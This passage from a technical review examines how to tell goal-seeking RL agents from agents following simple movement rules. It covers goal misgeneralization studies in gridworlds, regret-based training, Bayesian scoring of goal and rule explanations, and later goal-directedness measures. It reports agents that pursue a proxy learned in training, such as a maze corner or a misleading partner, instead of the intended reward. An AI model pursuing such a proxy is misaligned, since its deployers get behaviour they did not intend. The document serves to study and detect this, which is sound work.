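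Unlike the maze agents, this one receives its past rewards as an input, so the outcome-devaluation test from animal research can apply. It kept following the misleading partner even though it could observe the resulting penalties, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. That behavior fits a habit, but following the partner had led to the correct spheres in training, so the agent may never have learned that a penalty could be a reason to stop.

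The 100-episode comparison with the partner is easier to check by eye than the one in the monster grid. Shah and colleagues selected all the partner videos on their web page at random, but they label the main monster grid videos as cherry-picked and link to random ones.

### Training on levels where the goals part

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the corner maze, this time with the cheese usually in the top-left corner of a 13 by 13 grid. Each square had a 25 percent chance of being a wall, and the mouse started at a random open square. They varied the share of training levels that had the cheese elsewhere, from zero to 100 percent. Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random, the mice ignored cheese away from the corner until that share reached about 10 percent.

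The alternative method chooses training levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the current policy's return there. Suppose the cheese is 10 steps from the mouse and the discount factor is 0.999. The best possible return is 0.999⁹, or about 0.99. A mouse that goes to the empty corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is about 0.99. The training program stores high-regret levels and reuses them, and one version also makes copies with small changes. Levels with the cheese away from the corner therefore become more common as long as the mouse ignores the cheese. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods prevented the problem when only 1 percent of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner.

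These methods change which goal a new policy learns and don't test an existing policy. They might also discourage movement habits. If the cheese always stayed in the corner, a mouse that got stuck against certain walls would have high regret in the levels where that happened, while a mouse that could reach the corner from anywhere would have none. Training on the high-regret levels should then favor the more flexible mouse, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure this.

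The study's random starts make it more informative about the corner than the original maze. To check that the ordinary policies weren't simply incompetent, the study scored them on a reward for reaching the corner, and the scores were high. The simplest direction rule, "left if free, otherwise up", would often get stuck here. The squares to the left and above are both walls in 1 case out of 16, so the chance of making 12 moves without getting stuck is at most (15/16)¹², or about 46 percent. The high scores are therefore evidence against this rigid rule, but not against every rule that favors left and up, because an occasional random step could free the mouse from a small pocket.

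Even a perfect corner-seeker could reach the corner in only about 60 percent of test levels, so that is the maximum to use when comparing these scores. The corner is a wall in 25 percent of levels, and when it is open, other walls cut it off from the mouse in about 18 percent. The levels with a walled-up corner would also be useful probes, but the study gives no separate results for them.

The episodes could also be used to test what the mouse does after it reaches an empty corner, since they continue until it finds the cheese or 128 steps have passed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted only the first arrival, so their scores don't show whether the mouse stayed, wandered off or came back.

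The best-controlled comparison keeps the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed and moves the cheese to each of 122 positions. This tests retargeting from outside the policy. Mice trained with the stronger methods found the cheese in more positions, though they still missed it in a few. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, the same 122 runs could show whether it always ends in the corner.

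They also trained a mouse to reach cheese that usually lay on a dish, then tested it with the cheese and dish apart. The network's input marked the dish in six separate layers and the cheese in only one. Ordinary training on this input often produced a mouse that went to the dish, unless the cheese and dish were apart in about 1 percent of training levels. When the dish was marked in only one layer, all the training methods were fairly resistant to this problem, even when such levels were rarer. As with the color channels, how the input represents an object affects whether the mouse learns to go to it.

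### One score for each object

Brown and Young measured preferences on a much larger scale. Their 108 agents trained in random 8 by 8 mazes, 12 on a single colored shape and 96 on one shape and then another. Each agent then ran 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, almost 3 million episodes across all agents.

To find out whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score V for each agent and assumed that

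P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

Under this assumption, an agent's choices on some pairs predict its choices on others. Suppose an agent chooses a cross over a ring 80 percent of the time, and a ring over a diamond 70 percent of the time. Those odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. Multiplying them gives about 9.3 to 1, so the agent should choose a cross over a diamond about 90 percent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and correctly predicted the favored object in 89.73 percent of the rest.

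Consistent choices let scores from some pairs of objects predict the agent's choices in untested pairs. This is evidence that each object has a stable influence on the agent across many mazes and rivals. However, an iron ball released between two magnets would also roll consistently to the stronger one. The scores show which object the agent goes to, but not whether it could find another route there if the usual one were blocked.

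The scores measure preferences for objects rather than places because each episode has a new maze with the objects in new positions. An agent drawn to the top-right corner would meet each object there equally often, so its bias would look like indifference between the two. To measure a preference for places, an experimenter could put two identical objects in different parts of the same maze and vary the starting square. One score per place should then predict the agent's choices, after allowing for distance. If the choices depended only on the first available turn, those scores would predict the wrong choices from some starting squares.

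Brown and Young's agents usually favored shape over color, while the agent that chose the yellow gem favored color. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and the color-channel experiments show that the seed alone can change a preference. The networks, colors and shapes also differed between the two studies, so neither result supports a general rule about what small networks prefer.

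### The audit

The second column of the table names the target each agent appeared to pursue, and each test is marked for that target. "Run" means the researchers made the change the criterion requires and reported the result. "Partly run" means the situation occurred, but other things changed with it or the researchers measured something else. Random starts count toward equifinality, while displacement requires moving the agent within an otherwise unchanged layout. The last three rows cover agents from earlier sections: the CoinRun agent, the cheese-seeking network that Mini and colleagues edited, and the wall-following decision tree that got stuck in DistShift when Marton moved the goal and lava.

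No study ran a clean detour test. For the corner of the maze, the best candidate for a pursued location, every test was either partly run or not reported.

| Study | Apparent target | Equifinality | Detour | Displacement | New layouts | Retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, corner maze | Corner | Not reported | Partly run | Not reported | Partly run | Not reported |
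| Langosco and colleagues, line or gem | Gem | Not reported | Partly run | Not reported | Run | Partly run |
| Langosco and colleagues, keys and chests | Keys | Not reported | Partly run | Not reported | Run | Partly run |
| Shah and colleagues, monsters | Shields | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly run | Partly run |
| Shah and colleagues, trees | Trees | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly run |
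| Shah and colleagues, partner | Partner | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly run | Run |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training | Corner | Partly run | Partly run | Not reported | Partly run | Not reported |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, regret-based training | Cheese | Partly run | Partly run | Not reported | Run | Run |
| Brown and Young | Colored shapes | Partly run | Partly run | Not reported | Run | Partly run |
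| CoinRun | End of the level | Not reported | Not reported | Partly run | Partly run | Not reported |
| Mini and colleagues | Cheese | Not reported | Partly run | Partly run | Run | Run |
| Marton, DistShift | Goal square | Not reported | Partly run | Not reported | Run | Partly run |

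## Scoring goal and rule explanations against the data

After the probe trials, an experimenter can compare explanations by calculating how probable each one makes the recorded moves. Orseau and colleagues use this method to compare a family of goal-seekers with a family of simple reactive rules, which they call devices. The result depends heavily on which rules the second family contains.

### Goal-seekers, devices and Bayes' rule

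A device chooses its action from the current context, meaning whatever it can observe locally, such as a wall ahead. In each context it has a fixed but unknown probability of taking each action, and the method treats all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely beforehand. Let A be the number of actions, T_c the number of moves made in context c, and T_c,i the number of those moves that were action i. Averaged over all devices, the probability of the recorded moves is

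M_d = ∏_c [ (A − 1)! · ∏_i T_c,i! / (T_c + A − 1)! ].

With one context and two actions, this means predicting each move from the earlier ones. If the agent always moves right, the predicted probabilities of moving right are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and M_d is their product.

A goal-seeker has a goal u. It takes one of the best actions for reaching u with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The method treats every error rate ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If there are two actions and one of them is always better, the probability of T moves that include T⁺ good ones is

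π_u = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)],

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ moves out of T. With more actions, π_u is also divided by the number of equally good actions at each good move, and by the number of worse actions at each bad one. M_g is the average of π_u over all the goals, weighted by their prior probabilities. Orseau and colleagues give the two families equal prior odds, so by Bayes' rule

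P(goal-seeker | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In the most general version, the devices are all possible computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so the device family can imitate any goal-seeker with a penalty that doesn't grow with the length of the record. The comparison is therefore useful only if the experimenter limits what devices can do. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing slow programs, and in their experiments they allow only simple rules.

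### Six test runs

The test environment was a gridworld with walls and four colored balloons, each a possible goal. A device's context was the kind of square ahead plus the last action, giving 24 possible contexts. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so lower scores are better, and a score one point lower means a probability about 2.7 times higher.

| Run | Devices | Goal-seekers |
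|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The wall-following run clearly scores as a device. The table in the paper gives a gap of 25 points and the printed posterior implies about 17, but either gap puts the probability of a goal-seeker below one in 10 million. The agent in this run follows a simpler rule than keeping a hand on the wall, which requires noticing openings to the side. These devices observe only the square ahead, so they can't represent the hand-on-the-wall rule, and the method might classify an agent that follows that rule as a goal-seeker.

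For the run that changes balloons, the table uses goal-seekers that can switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Goal-seekers that could not switch scored 92.14, which was worse than the devices' score.

The random run shows a weakness of relative scores. The method gives the devices a probability of 0.92, but guessing among the four actions would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than either family's score. An experimenter should therefore include chance among the candidates, because otherwise one of the families will win even when neither explains the run.

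### A nine-cell corridor

Suppose an agent can only move left or right. It starts in cell 1 of a nine-cell corridor and moves right eight times, to cell 9. With one context, the probability of this run under the devices is 8! · 0! / 9!, which is 1/9 or about 0.111.

Each of the nine cells is equally likely to be the goal. If the goal is cell j, the first j − 1 moves are good and the other 9 − j are bad, counting the step off the goal as bad. The average over the nine goals is

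M_g = (1/9) · (1/9) · [1/C(8,0) + 1/C(8,1) + … + 1/C(8,8)] = 2.371/81 ≈ 0.029.

The probability of a goal-seeker is therefore 0.029 / (0.029 + 0.111), or about 0.21.

The run does not favor a device over a goal-seeker heading for cell 9, because it has a probability of 1/9 under both. Devices come out as more probable only because the prior for goal-seekers is spread over nine cells, most of which fit the run poorly. If the experimenter had named cell 9 in advance as the only candidate goal, the two explanations would each have had a probability of 0.5.

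Under the formula, cell 1 fits as well as cell 9 because the error rate can be as high as 1, at which an agent always moves away from its goal. The two cells each get 42 percent of the goal-seekers' posterior probability. Capping the error rate at one half raises cell 9's share to 84 percent and, in this example, leaves the goal-seekers' total probability unchanged.

Next, the experimenter lengthens the corridor to 17 cells and puts the agent in cell 17. It moves left eight times, back to cell 9. The probability of the two runs together is 8! · 8! / 17!, or about 0.0000046, under the one-context devices, and about 0.0070 under goal-seekers with the original nine goals. The probability that the agent is a goal-seeker rises from 0.21 to 0.9993.

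That figure is so high partly because a one-context device can turn around only by chance. A device that uses its last action as context can learn to keep going in the same direction. If the agent faces right when the experimenter puts it down in cell 17, only one turn is surprising under this explanation, and the probability of a goal-seeker is 0.83. A second run of the same kind raises it to 0.97. But if the agent faces left when put down, "keep going" explains both runs perfectly and the probability falls to 0.36. The agent should therefore face away from the target after a displacement, at least if the policy can tell which way it is facing.

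### The scripted paths in Langosco and colleagues' test

Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison between goal-seekers and devices. To test it, they scored four types of path in a 20 by 20 gridworld, treating every accessible square as a possible goal. The first two columns of numbers are again negative logarithms.

| Type of path | Goal-seekers | Devices | Probability of a goal-seeker |
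|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The gap of 15.9 points for goal misgeneralization means odds of about 8 million to one, but it is not evidence about the trained maze networks, because Langosco and colleagues scripted all of these paths. For goal misgeneralization, the script took a shortest path from a random start to the goal's old position, to match the behavior they had seen in the corner maze. For the capability failure, it followed the earlier example of an agent that wanders until it crosses its memorized route, here for at most 50 random steps. The test shows that the formulas can identify a shortest-path planner, but behavioral tests are still needed to determine whether the networks resemble one.

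The rival devices were also weak. According to the paper's appendix, their only input was the type of the next square (empty, wall, start or goal) in the direction of their last action. This input didn't include their position or which direction they were facing, so none could represent "right if free, otherwise up".

### What a stronger device would change

In the open 9 by 9 grid from the earlier examples, an agent that follows "right if free, otherwise up" starts at (1,1) facing right, runs along the bottom row, and climbs to (9,9) in 16 moves. The grid has no objects, and all 81 squares are equally likely goals. If goal-seekers choose at random between equally short routes, the probability of this run is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. The table compares goal-seekers with four kinds of device.

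| What the device observes | Probability of the run | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of square ahead | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.98 |
| The square ahead and its last action | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.19 |
| Whether the square to its right is free | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.07 |
| Its own position | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999 |

A movement rule produced this run, but the estimated probability that a goal-seeker produced it is 0.98 when the alternatives are devices like those of Langosco and colleagues. The probability drops to 0.07 when the devices can represent a preferred direction.

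A device that takes its position as input scores worst on a single run because it has to learn an action for each square separately. It catches up if the agent repeats the same run, and from the 20th repetition on it scores better than the goal-seeking models. Those models assume a random choice between right and up on each of the eight moves along the bottom row, which lowers the probability they give the observed moves by a factor of 256 per run. The same penalty would apply if the policy did pursue the corner but always moved sideways first.

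The experimenter can correct this by giving the goal-seekers a tie-breaking rule too. If they always move sideways first, their probability in the third row rises from 0.07 to 0.95, even though the run is the same. Both explanations predict every move in the run, so the score reflects only how the experimenter set up the two families.

### Later measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than chance does. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, starts from a proposed reward. For each level of success, it takes the most random policy that achieves that level. In a standard decision process, these policies π_β differ only in a number β that sets how strongly the agent favors rewarding actions. With A actions, the score of a policy π is

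MEG = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/A) ) ].

A random policy scores 0. A policy that always takes the single best action scores ln A per decision, the maximum. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and takes one step. It scores 0.69 if it always goes toward the cheese and 0.19 if it does so 80 percent of the time. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. This is the same problem as in the corridor, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance would fix it.

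The researchers tested the measure in a 4 by 10 gridworld with a cliff and wind. As the policy took more random actions, its score fell toward 0. Scores also fell when they enlarged the goal region, since doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is optimizing for the goal.

The measure compares a goal with chance, not with a movement rule. Suppose the reward in the nine-cell corridor is for being in cell 9 after eight moves. A policy that always moves right scores 8 × ln 2, or 5.5, the same as one that pursues cell 9. If half the runs start in cell 17 of the longer corridor, the policy that always moves right scores only 2.1, while one that returns to cell 9 still scores 5.5. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the situations tested and suggest that changing the environment might help distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

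Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from how a policy might have arisen. One procedure picks a policy at random, and another picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Their score is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

A classifier trained to guess which procedure produced a given policy provides an estimate of the ratio, G. If the two procedures are equally common and the classifier gives the random-reward procedure a probability of 0.8, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A stricter version gives reward in only a few states.

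In small, randomly generated environments with 10 states, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Tests on policies for a taxi game were inconclusive. Xu and Rivera altered trained policies to stay put less often and were surprised that the classifier then rated them as more goal-directed. Like maximum-entropy goal-directedness, the score can also be high for a policy that has no destination, because "always move right" is optimal for any reward found only at the right-hand end.

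### Limits on inferring goals from behavior

Without limits on the possible goals, almost any policy can count as goal-seeking. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy is deterministic if and only if some combination of a goal and an environment makes it the only optimal policy. Every deterministic movement rule therefore has a goal that fits it perfectly, as long as strange goals are allowed.

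*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference, and suggests that observers could choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) applies this approach even to thermostats, treating them as if they were agents whether or not they are.

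These arguments are good reasons not to treat 0.21 or 0.9999 as a property of the network. They matter less for the narrower question of whether a policy pursues a location. The corner-seeker and the direction rule predict different final squares in the pocket test, and where the policy ends up doesn't depend on what an observer calls an agent.

Even when a system is known to have a goal, its behavior in one environment may not determine its behavior in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a system acts on an internal model of the world and knows the effects of its actions in training. They work out which decisions an observer can rule out in a new environment.

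In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two internal models fit the training data equally well. When a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure, the first model gives treatment 1 an 80 percent chance of success and treatment 0 a 20 percent chance. The second model gives treatment 1 a 40 percent chance and treatment 0 an 80 percent chance. The observer doesn't know which model the AI uses and so can't predict its choice.

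Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI knows which part of the environment has changed but not how, an observer can't use its earlier behavior to rule out any decision. Behavior in several known environments puts tighter limits on what the AI might decide. If the AI pursues a proxy, the observer can set such limits only by also assuming something about how the proxy relates to the training reward.

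These results assume that a system optimizes a goal, so they can't show that a policy has one. An observer of a trained policy who also allows for movement rules has at least as many possible behaviors to consider.

### Rules for a fair comparison

The explanations being compared should include the strongest movement rule the experimenter can write, using every local cue the network receives. This rule should handle ordinary training levels about as well as the policy does, because a rule that gets stuck there will fit the data worse for reasons unrelated to goals. Goal and rule explanations need the same allowances for stray steps and tie-breaking.

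The experimenter should estimate error rates and tie-breaking on ordinary levels, hold them constant, and then score probe trials that were not used in the fitting. In the 9 by 9 grid with the pocket, a corner-seeker that starts at (5,1) reaches (9,9) in 14 moves. The direction rule correctly predicts 12 of them and misses only the step left and the first step up. If both explanations allow a 5 percent chance of error, divided equally among the three other actions, the 12 moves that both predict don't affect the comparison. Each of the other two favors the corner-seeker by 0.95 / (0.05/3), or 57 to one, and together they favor it by 3,249 to one.

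Repeated runs count as separate evidence only if the policy's choices can vary. If a memoryless policy always takes its most probable action, 100 identical runs give the same information as one, and the experimenter needs new layouts instead.

The list of explanations should also include mixtures of goals and movement rules. Suppose a policy that samples its actions goes to the place in six runs of a probe and follows the movement rule in the other four. If each pure explanation allows a 5 percent chance of the other outcome, the results are 361 times more probable under the place explanation than under the rule, even though four of the ten runs contradict the place explanation. A mixture that treats every possible share of runs to the place as equally likely makes the results about 94 times more probable than the pure place explanation does. For policies that switch within a run, researchers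 can extend the goal-switching method of Orseau and colleagues to include switches between goals and movement rules.

Capability failures need a separate count, because an agent that is stuck can appear to follow a movement rule perfectly. If an agent presses right against a wall 40 times, as the movement rule predicts, a naive score counts 40 errors against the corner-seeking explanation. At the same error rate, those errors cancel the evidence from 20 successful detours. But if the policy has no memory and receives the same picture each time, the 40 presses reflect one repeated choice. The experimenter should count them once, and only if a matched control shows that the policy can make the move it failed to make. Arghal and colleagues describe a similar adjustment by Everitt and colleagues, which measures an agent's goal-directedness relative to what it is capable of doing.
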